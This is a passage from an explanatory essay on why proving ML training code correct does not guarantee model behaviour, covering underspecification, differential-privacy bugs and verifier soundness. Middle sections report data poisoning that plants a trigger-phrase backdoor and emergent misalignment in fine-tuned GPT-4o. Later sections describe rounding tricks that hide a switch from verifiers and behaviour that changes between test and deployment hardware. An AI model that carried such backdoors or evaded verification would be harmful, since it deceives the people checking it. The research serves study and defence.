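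The low overhead depends on a strong assumption. The recording software runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot extract, imitate or modify its core, which is deliberately hard to read. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, relies on cryptography alone. The person checking the record must also know the starting weights.

A valid record shows that the declared program produced the weights, but not that the program is correct. If a script never resets its gradients, the replay repeats the mistake, so the results still match. Certigrad's theorem complements this guarantee because it could rule out errors in the gradients themselves.

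### Certigrad's theorem, term by term

| Term | What it stands for | The theorem also holds for |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Any network that meets the preconditions | A network too small for its task |
| *θ* | Any weights that meet the preconditions | Random weights before training |
| *X* | The values computed from a training example | A picture with the wrong label |
| cost | The loss that the programmer chose | A loss with its sign reversed |
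| E | The average over random draws | Single draws whose gradients are far off |
| ∇ | The slope of the expected loss at *θ* | A slope that leads to a poor solution |

Convergence is not in the equation, which describes the gradient at one setting of the weights and includes neither a learning rate nor a sequence of updates. Suppose the loss is *θ*² and the learning rate is 1.1. Each update then changes *θ* to

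*θ* − 1.1 × 2*θ* = −1.2*θ*

so the weight moves further from the minimum every time, although every gradient is correct.

The equation also has no term for the quality of the data, since the training examples are only numbers from which the network computes a loss. It has no separate symbol for the final weights, because *θ* stands for any setting of the weights, and it doesn't include the network's output for a picture outside the training data.

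## Why does correct training code not guarantee what the trained model does?

Suppose someone extended Certigrad's theorem to a whole training pipeline, including the data loading, the optimizer and the rounding. The result would be a proof that the program carries out its training algorithm exactly. In symbols, for every dataset *D* and every random seed *r*,

*P*(*D*, *r*) = *A*(*D*, *r*)

We call this condition pipeline correctness. *P* gives the weights the program produces, and *A* gives the weights the algorithm prescribes. The seed is the number the program uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting weights.

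A bank that reads cheques with the digit classifier needs something else. It has a requirement Φ, for instance that a 1 with a stray pen mark still counts as a 1. Model correctness means that for every relevant input *x*,

Φ(*x*, *f*(*w*, *x*)) is true

where *f*(*w*, *x*) is the network's output with the trained weights *w*.

The equation for pipeline correctness contains neither Φ nor *x*, so it stays the same whatever the bank wants. To get from pipeline correctness to model correctness, someone would also have to prove that the weights *A*(*D*, *r*) satisfy Φ on every relevant input. That is a statement about an algorithm and a dataset, and checking the program cannot settle it. (A few requirements hold for any weights at all, and for those the code is enough.)

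### Two thermometers

A model with two weights is enough to show the gap. Two thermometers hang side by side, and the model estimates the temperature from their readings as

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

In the training data, both thermometers always show the true temperature. For a single example in which both read 1, the squared-error loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², and its gradient with respect to each weight is 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1). If the weights add up to 0 at the start, both gradients are −2, and one step with a learning rate of 0.25 raises each weight by 0.5.

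| Starting weights | Weights after one step | Loss | Output for readings of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

All three runs follow the rule *w* ← *w* − *ηg* exactly, and all three models pass any test in which the thermometers agree. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because every example gives both weights the same gradient and training therefore never changes the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂.

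Now one thermometer fails, and the readings are 1 and 0. The right answer is 1 if the second thermometer is broken and 0 if the first is. Nothing in the training data determines which answer is right, and a correct program can return any of the three models.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate

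*β* − 1/*T*

where *β* measures how fast infected people infect others and *T* is the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. With *β* = 0.3 and *T* = 5, infections grow by about 10% a day, and with *β* = 0.15 and *T* = 20 they grow equally fast. But the first pair of values leads to a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 30%. When D'Amour's team fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of *T* at which the fitting started.

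Training examples determine even less about a large network, because it often has more weights than there are examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) discusses the simplest case, a linear model with more weights than examples. Such a model can usually fit any labels in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent from zero tends towards the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (0.5, 0.5) in the thermometer example. This fit often works well. A method that computes it directly misread only 1.2% of MNIST's test digits. But smaller weights don't reliably mean fewer errors. When the team preprocessed the pictures differently, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, and the error fell by half.

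### Changing only the seed

To see how much of a model's behavior real training pipelines leave undetermined, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, 50 times, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 models on ordinary images from ImageNet, the training dataset, and on harder images.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
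| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models performed almost identically on ordinary pictures, but their performance varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A model's score on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones, so choosing the seed that did best on the usual test would not have selected the most robust model. The effect was much weaker for objects in unusual settings.

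The same team fine-tuned ten copies of a medical network that detects eye disease in pictures of the retina. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller dataset.) The copies differed more in performance on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

Fine-tuned copies of the same language model can behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

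*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent of the thermometer example in English grammar. Models were trained to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?". Every such pair in the training data fits two rules, either moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that has barked can swim", the first rule correctly gives "Can the dog that has barked swim?", while the second gives "Has the dog that barked can swim?". The training text also contained plain statements, 90% of them with a structure that favours the correct rule. Of 80 six-layer models trained on this text with different seeds, most scored 100% on new sentences like this one, but some scored 0%.

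Nobody had proved the code in these experiments correct. But all the runs in a comparison used the same code, so the code alone cannot account for the differences between them.

Seeds do not always matter this much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar within each size, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. The models agreed less on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger models may differ less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that they grow more alike again late in training, while the smallest models never do.

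Some of the apparent variation between runs also comes from the particular questions in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. A one-point gap between two seeds may therefore be due only to the choice of test questions, but a range from 0% to 66.2% is too wide to explain this way.

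Models that give the same answers can still reach them differently. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on each of several financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. The networks performed about equally well, but standard methods for explaining a prediction often gave conflicting results for the same applicant. If a bank must give reasons for refusing a loan, those reasons may depend on the model's starting weights.

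### Random labels

CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Zhang, Bengio and their team gave every training picture a random class, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained several networks on the relabelled data without changing the pictures, the code or any settings.

| Network and training labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
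|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, true labels | 99.80–100% | about 50% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, random labels | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception network fitted the random labels as perfectly as the true ones, but after training on the random labels, it did no better than guessing on new pictures. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures and 1,000 classes, a network trained on random labels reached 95.2% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set.

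*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network able to represent only simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels in the experiment. Such a limit therefore cannot be the reason these networks do well on real data.

The result also limits what anyone could prove about the code. Pipeline correctness covers every dataset, including one with random labels. No program can produce an accurate classifier from all of them, so a theorem about accuracy needs an assumption about the data, such as how the labels relate to the pictures.

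### 250 documents

Changing a tiny part of the training data can change what the model does, even when the code is correct. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 training documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained each combination of model, amount of text and number of added documents with three random seeds.

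A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a hidden behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a similar hidden behaviour, but only slowly.

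Without the phrase, the models wrote normally, so an ordinary test would have revealed no problem. A proof that the pipeline was correct would not have revealed one either, because the program was required to learn from the text it received, and it did.

### Bad advice about cars

Training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each question. They fine-tuned copies of the language model GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers, then asked the copies 44 questions on other subjects.

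The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on incorrect answers often gave malicious or illegal advice. One copy, trained only on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Researchers later found emergent misalignment in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside the training subject, respectively. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

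The OpenAI team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. The team suggests that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a malicious one makes bad advice about cars more likely, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning, but it also affects everything else the model writes. "Give bad advice about cars" and "be malicious" both fit the fine-tuning data, but they lead to different behavior outside it.

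### If code, data and seed are all fixed

A sceptic could reply that every one of these experiments changed something. The weights are fixed once the code, the data, the seed and the order of the arithmetic are all fixed, and Donaghy's team did fix that order when training their language model. Whether the resulting weights satisfy Φ is then a mathematical fact.

That is correct, and in small cases people can work out what the trained model will do. The thermometer model, started at (0.5, −0.5), must end at (1, 0), so it will always ignore the second thermometer. For the digit classifier, the same derivation requires carrying out all 9,375 updates on the actual pictures. The result is 101,770 numbers, and someone still has to find out what the network does with them on every relevant input. This work is verification of the trained model, and it must be repeated for each new seed. *Refereed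 Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction, describing methods for checking that someone has run a learning algorithm correctly as "a far cry from assessing performance of a model".

Fixing the training data makes it possible to prove more. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses formal methods to bound how much the result of training changes when the examples in a given dataset change slightly. This bound limits the expected gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. The method works for classifiers trained on top of large language models, but not yet for the language models themselves. The limit applies to average performance on the kinds of data seen in training, so it would not cover a broken thermometer if none had occurred there.

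The certificates in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) prove the value of a measure that tends to be low in models that do well on new data, but they do not prove that a low value leads to good performance.

### The loss as a specification

Another reply is that the model does have a specification, namely the loss. The loss is precise, anyone can compute it, and a low loss on held-out data is good evidence that a model will do well on similar data.

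But the loss depends only on the model's outputs for the examples in the dataset. All three thermometer models have a loss of zero, and the network with random labels fits its training examples perfectly. The loss is also an average, so it can be low even if the model always fails on rare inputs, such as texts containing one particular phrase.

Sometimes a lower loss even goes with worse behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on narrow data such as risky financial advice. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned its answers to other questions became. Using one model and one dataset, the researchers also varied how the learning rate changed during training, to look for a solution that fitted the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found none that was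 meaningfully better. In this experiment, unlike in the thermometer example, the data largely determined how the model would behave elsewhere, even though the loss did not measure that behaviour.

### Adding what is missing

If the loss leaves too much open, a better specification might close the gap. For the thermometers it does. Add one training example in which the readings are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 1. The weights must now satisfy

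*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₁ = 1

so only (1, 0) has a loss of zero, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any start. The new example contains a fact that was in neither the code nor the old data, which is that the first thermometer is the one to trust. Somebody had to know it.

For many tasks, nobody can fully specify what the model should do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that recognising a cat in a picture has no mathematical definition, which is why people use deep learning for such tasks. People can still specify parts of the task, for example that slightly brightening a picture of a cat should not change the model's answer.

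A trained model can fail a requirement even when its developers have specified it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes properties that a design guarantees before training from properties that people must verify on the model afterwards. A design may guarantee less than its developers expect. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) concerns models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The researchers wrote four specifications based on physics and constrained training so that, as certain inputs increased, the predictions could only rise or only fall. This guaranteed one specification. The models still violated the other three, which involved thresholds and combinations of conditions, and only checking the trained models revealed this.

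### Bugs and bad models

Correct and faulty code can each lead to a good or a bad model:

| | Accurate on new pictures | No better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Code without a known bug | TensorFlow's digit classifier, with 97.82% | Inception trained on random labels, with 9.78% |
| Code with a bug | A digit classifier that applies softmax twice can still learn to read digits | A digit classifier whose script rescales the training labels, with about 10% |

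A single bug can ruin a model whose data and design are good, as the reversed reward did at OpenAI. But correct code ensures only that training produces the weights the algorithm prescribes for the given dataset and seed, and those weights may be good or bad.

Problems caused by training data can usually be fixed by changing the data. Training on insecure code had made one copy of GPT-4o misaligned. Wang's team trained that copy for 35 more steps on secure code, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The training program did not need to be fixed.

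## Which properties of a trained model can be proved from its code?

If a property holds for every setting of the weights, nobody needs to know which setting training will produce. For a requirement Φ and a network *f*, the statement to prove is

Φ(*x*, *f*(*w*, *x*))  for all inputs *x* and all weights *w*

People can prove such a statement once, before training starts, as with equivalence proofs. Other guarantees come from the training algorithm and hold for every dataset.

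### Guarantees from the architecture

The digit classifier's ten scores become probabilities through softmax:

*p*ᵢ = *e*^*s*ᵢ / (*e*^*s*₁ + … + *e*^*s*₁₀)

The ten probabilities are fractions whose shared denominator is the sum of their numerators, so they add up to 1 whatever the weights are, apart from rounding.

Language models have a more useful guarantee of this type. During training, a model predicts every next token of a text at once, so its prediction at position 2 must not depend on token 3. Otherwise it could simply copy the answer. Tokens exchange information only in attention layers, where each position takes a weighted average of values from other positions. A causal mask replaces the scores of later tokens with −∞ before softmax turns the scores into shares of that average:

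| At position 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score after the mask | 1 | 2 | −∞ |
| Share of the average | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |

Token 3 gets no share because *e*^(−∞) = 0. The other layers process each position separately. If a layer's input at every position depends only on that token and earlier ones, so does its output, and by induction this holds for the whole network. Floating point allows one exception. If the value at token 3 is NaN, the later token does affect the earlier position, because 0 × NaN is NaN.

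Programmers can also choose an architecture to obtain a property they want. Suppose a bank wants to ensure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. If no weight is negative and every activation function is increasing, a rise in income cannot lower any unit's output, so it cannot lower the score. The code can keep the weights from being negative by using |*w*| in place of each weight *w*. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces the method to 1993 and explains that inputs such as debt, which should only lower the score, need a negative sign just in the first layer.

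The constraint excludes some functions the bank may want. With ReLU, the score can rise with income at a steady or growing rate, but it can never level off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) shows that alternating ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, *x*), solves this problem. For example, 1 + min(0, *x* − 1) rises until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. Four such layers can approximate any monotone function, but the constraint makes training more sensitive to the starting weights.

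Symmetry can be built in too. Let turn(*x*) be the picture *x* rotated by 180 degrees, and define

*F*(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) + *f*(turn(*x*))) / 2

Rotating a picture by 180° twice restores it, so *F* gives the same output for a picture and its rotated copy, whatever the weights of *f*. This property suits microscope images, which have no right way up, but it would prevent a digit classifier from telling a 6 from a 9.

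### Limiting the effect of small changes

A network is *K*-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *K* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The bars on the right denote the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a network's output means yes when *f*(*x*) is positive and no when it is negative. Changing the answer requires moving *f*(*x*) past zero, so no input change smaller than |*f*(*x*)| / *K* can do it. With *K* = 1 and an output of 0.3, no input change smaller than 0.3 can change the answer.

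The constants of successive layers multiply, so the bound for an ordinary deep network is usually too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds an image network from layers that never increase distances. The network's matrices only rotate or reflect their input, its activation function takes absolute values, and it shifts pictures instead of using convolutions. An ordinary training step would turn the matrices into ones that can stretch their input, so the software updates each one by a small rotation and corrects the accumulated errors after every pass through the data.

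The software can then prove, for each test picture, whether any change up to a chosen size could alter the answer:

| Pictures | Size of change | Correct answers | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion weights. Ordinary ResNet-50 networks, which are far smaller, averaged 75.9% in the experiment with 50 seeds. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but it suggests that the guarantee still reduces accuracy a lot on difficult pictures. The reduction is smaller on digits. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports 97.1% accuracy on MNIST with *K* = 9.8, close to the digit classifier's 97.82%. However, with that *K*, each certificate covers a change only about a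 tenth as large as it would with *K* = 1.

The changes covered are also small. A change of size 36/255 can alter one pixel by 36 grey levels, or all 784 pixels of a digit by about 1.3 levels each. A stray pen mark that turns ten white pixels black has size √10 ≈ 3.16, about 22 times as large.

### Differential privacy

A training algorithm can guarantee that the weights reveal little about any single training example. Let *M*(*D*) be the weights that a randomised algorithm produces from dataset *D*. The algorithm is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for all datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and every set *S* of possible weights,

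Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

With *ε* = 0.21 and *δ* = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 10% chance without someone's picture has at most a 12.3% chance with it. The same limit applies to anything people later compute from the weights, such as the model's answers. Protection is weaker for a person who contributed many examples.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google and Meta have both used it, and Google trained the language model VaultGemma with differential privacy. One step looks like this:

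```
for each example i in a random batch:
    g[i] = gradient(i)
    g[i] = g[i] * min(1, C / length(g[i]))    # clip
total   = sum(g) + noise
weights = weights - rate * total / expected_batch_size
```

Suppose there is one weight, the limit *C* is 1, and three examples have gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 50. Clipping reduces the 50 to 1, so the total before noise is 1.2, or 0.2 if the third example is absent. Without clipping, the totals would be 50.2 and 0.2. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, a noisy total of *t* is

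*e*^((*t* − 0.7)/25)

times as likely with the third example as without it. At *t* = 10 this ratio is only 1.45. It has no upper limit as *t* grows, but very large totals are extremely unlikely, and *δ* allows for them.

Privacy loss adds up over training steps. If each of *k* steps is (*ε*, *δ*)-private, the whole run is at worst (*kε*, *kδ*)-private. More careful calculations give much tighter bounds, partly because a random batch usually leaves out any given example.

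Nobody can confirm this guarantee from the finished weights alone, because it concerns the probabilities of all the weights that training might have produced. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) therefore argues for verifying the training process. For this guarantee, a proof about the code is also a proof about what the model can reveal, and a bug in the code can make the guarantee false.

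### A privacy guarantee that was false

One published training method appeared to reach 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with *ε* = 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous best. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the method's code by training 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled picture. They tried to tell from each model's loss on that picture whether the model had trained on it.

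Their test was positive for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the picture and 174 of those that had not. That is a ratio of about 28, but *ε* = 0.21 allows only about 1.23. After accounting for chance, the team concluded that *ε* was almost certainly above 2.79. A thousand models, or about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the original figure with 99% confidence.

The error arose because the code averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each example's gradient by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping. One example could still change the result by the full clipping limit. But the code set the noise as if the division came after clipping, which would have made that change 4,096 times smaller. Correcting the noise made the model significantly less accurate. Tramèr's team knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

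Such bugs remain common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, replays the same random outputs in both runs, and checks for differences that should not exist. With it, they found that Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, calculates the expected batch size from the dataset's exact size, which is supposed to be private. The leak matters mainly for small datasets.

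### Machine-checked privacy

Proofs can rule out such errors. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, which contains over 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. SampCert proves from the definitions how privacy losses add up and that later computation on a private result causes no further loss. It also includes programs that generate random noise, and proves that they produce exactly the required distributions. These programs use whole numbers and fractions because attackers have exploited rounding in floating-point noise to extract private data.

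Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's noise generators in its privacy products. The proofs still depend on unverified code, which is 57 lines of C++ in one version and a translation into Python in the version Amazon deployed. They also assume a good source of random bytes.

SampCert does not cover DP-SGD. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) proves a privacy bound for a related algorithm in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Sato describes the bound as rough. The algorithm adds noise to each example's gradient, while standard DP-SGD adds it once per batch. The draft also gives a counterexample to a standard lemma about DP-SGD, but the counterexample depends on this difference. If the random batch is empty, Sato's algorithm adds no noise, while standard DP-SGD still does.

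Few developers use formal tools for privacy. Cebere's team attributes this to the need to learn specialised languages and rewrite existing programs in them.

### Bounds on the average error

Statistics gives a guarantee that needs almost nothing from the training code. Choose *n* new examples at random from the source that the model will face, and measure its error rate on them. Hoeffding's inequality states that

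Pr(|measured error − true error| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nt*²)

For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the right side must equal 0.01, so

*t* = √(ln 200 / 20,000) ≈ 0.016

The measured error is then within 1.6 percentage points of the true error. For the digit classifier, which misread 2.18% of its test pictures, the true error would be between about 0.6% and 3.8%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

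The inequality applies to any model, even one trained by faulty code. Data leakage, such as repeatedly using the same test data to choose between models, invalidates it.

Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved a one-sided version of this bound in Coq, together with one that uses only training data. Training picks the weights to fit its examples, so the second bound has to cover every setting that it might have picked. If there are *H* settings and *m* training examples, the chance that the true accuracy is more than *t* below the training accuracy is at most

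*H* *e*^(−2*mt*²)

They applied both bounds to small networks with ten hidden units, trained on 240,000 pictures to read handwritten digits. Each bound has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

| Size of each weight | Training accuracy | Accuracy proved from training pictures | Accuracy proved from 40,000 test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

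The bound from training data weakens quickly as networks grow. The digit classifier has 101,770 weights of 32 bits each and only 60,000 training pictures. This gives a margin of over 400 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out any error rate.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that also apply when there are infinitely many possible settings. These bounds replace the number of settings with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a family can match random plus and minus signs attached to the examples. For linear models with limited weights and inputs, this measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, even if the model has very many weights. But a network that can fit random labels perfectly, as Inception did, can match almost any signs, so the bound is again useless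 for such networks.

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalised a larger body of this theory, with people planning the proofs and AI agents writing the details. The work exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated. Errors in the theory are therefore becoming less of a concern, but checking a proof does not strengthen a weak bound.

All these bounds concern the average over one source of examples. Suppose one text in a million contains the phrase that makes a poisoned language model write gibberish. These failures add only 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, and a random test of 10,000 texts has a 99% chance of including no text with the phrase. But an attacker who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time. The bounds also stop applying if the source changes, as it did when the eye-disease network received pictures from a new type of camera.

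### What a bank could learn from the code

For the cheque-reading classifier, the code settles some questions better than others:

| Question | What can be proved without examining the weights |
|---|---|
| Does it recognise a smudged 7? | Nothing about a particular 7, though fresh test pictures give a limit on the average error |
| Can a stray pen mark make it read a 1 as a 4? | How far the mark can move the scores, if the network is Lipschitz by construction |
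| What does it do with a picture that is not a digit? | It always spreads a total probability of 1 over the ten digits |
| Do the weights reveal whether a certain cheque was in the training data? | A limit on how much they reveal, if the training code correctly implements DP-SGD |

Unfortunately, the code proves that even a picture that is not a digit, such as a photograph of a cat, receives digit probabilities that sum to 1, because the architecture has no way to answer "none of these". The code only partly answers the question about pen marks, because the bank also needs the trained network's scores for the 1 in question.

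Programmers can add a guarantee wherever a short piece of code can recognise a violation. If a network controls a heater, one more line can keep its output between 5 and 30 degrees:

*y* = min(30, max(5, *f*(*w*, *x*)))

Output limits written into the code hold for every setting of the weights, though a temperature within them, such as 30 degrees, may still be wrong. No comparable line of code ensures that a model reads a smudged 7 correctly or gives honest advice, because a program that could reliably recognise a wrong answer would have to solve most of the task itself.

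## Does a proof about a trained model hold for the software that runs it?

Whether a stray pen mark can make the digit classifier read a 1 as a 4 depends on its 101,770 weights, so someone has to analyse the trained network itself. Programs called neural network verifiers do this. Given a file of weights *w*, a picture *x*₀ and a limit *ε*, a verifier tries to prove that no small change alters the answer:

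answer(*w*, *x*) = answer(*w*, *x*₀)  for every picture *x* within *ε* of *x*₀

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one is faster but sometimes finds neither. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties. But most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, while the software that runs it uses floating-point arithmetic. Many verifiers also round in their own calculations.

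### A jump that exact arithmetic rules out

A one-line program is enough to show the problem:

*f*(*x*) = (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic *f*(*x*) = *x*, so changing the input by 0.2 changes the output by 0.2. In the 32-bit format, where numbers near 100,000,000 lie 8 apart, the program behaves differently:

| *x* | Exact result | 32-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
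| 4.1 | 4.1 | 8 |

The proof about *f* is valid, but the running program violates the guarantee because of the order in which it performs the operations. If it subtracted the two large numbers first, it would return *x* and the guarantee would hold.

Rounding can also break the guarantee that a higher income never lowers a credit score. That guarantee requires every activation function to be increasing. SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), is increasing in exact arithmetic, but in Manino and colleagues' example, raising its 32-bit input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers its output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. Whether such a small drop matters depends on the rest of the network.

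### False proofs for real networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the complete verifier MIPVerify on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10. They darkened each image until the verifier could barely prove its label stable, then searched for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They tried 32 images from each dataset with five convolution implementations available in PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases.

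The search succeeded in 82 of them, which means the verifier had declared a false statement proved. The proof was false in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 50 of the other 256. The pictures were deliberately chosen to be borderline, so these rates do not measure how often an ordinary proof is false.

A person who controls the weights can do far more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues added a hidden switch to an MNIST classifier that depended on a sum that rounding changes, as in *f* above. The verifier MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test pictures were misread or could be misread after a small change, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%. The network and the verifier used the same 64-bit format but added the numbers in different orders.

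The team also found a defence in changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. This disabled the switch about half of the time and left the accuracy at 98.11%. In a test where the switch survived, the verifier then detected it for 98.3% of the test pictures. The team expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

Incomplete verifiers might be safer, because they overestimate how much the output can change, which leaves some slack for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has been proved correct for networks that use exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image networks, a search of the certified test pictures found no false guarantees for input changes of the usual sizes. It found them only for changes of about 0.000002 or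 less, which are far too small to matter.

Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights so that large numbers cancelled out inside it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, the network gave a nearby picture a different answer when it ran. Murray also cites networks whose hidden behaviour depends on details of the computer that runs them, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers. Such a network could behave well on the computer used for testing but badly on the one where it is deployed.

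Rounding in the certifier can produce false guarantees even if nobody has tampered with the network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found such guarantees for unaltered test pictures, and Murray explains that rounding had led the certifiers to overstate how large a change was safe. On this evidence, a bank that trained its own classifier has little to fear from rounding in the 32-bit network, provided the verifier's own calculation is sound. The risk is greater for a bank that bought its classifier from a stranger.

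### Differences between the verified and the running model

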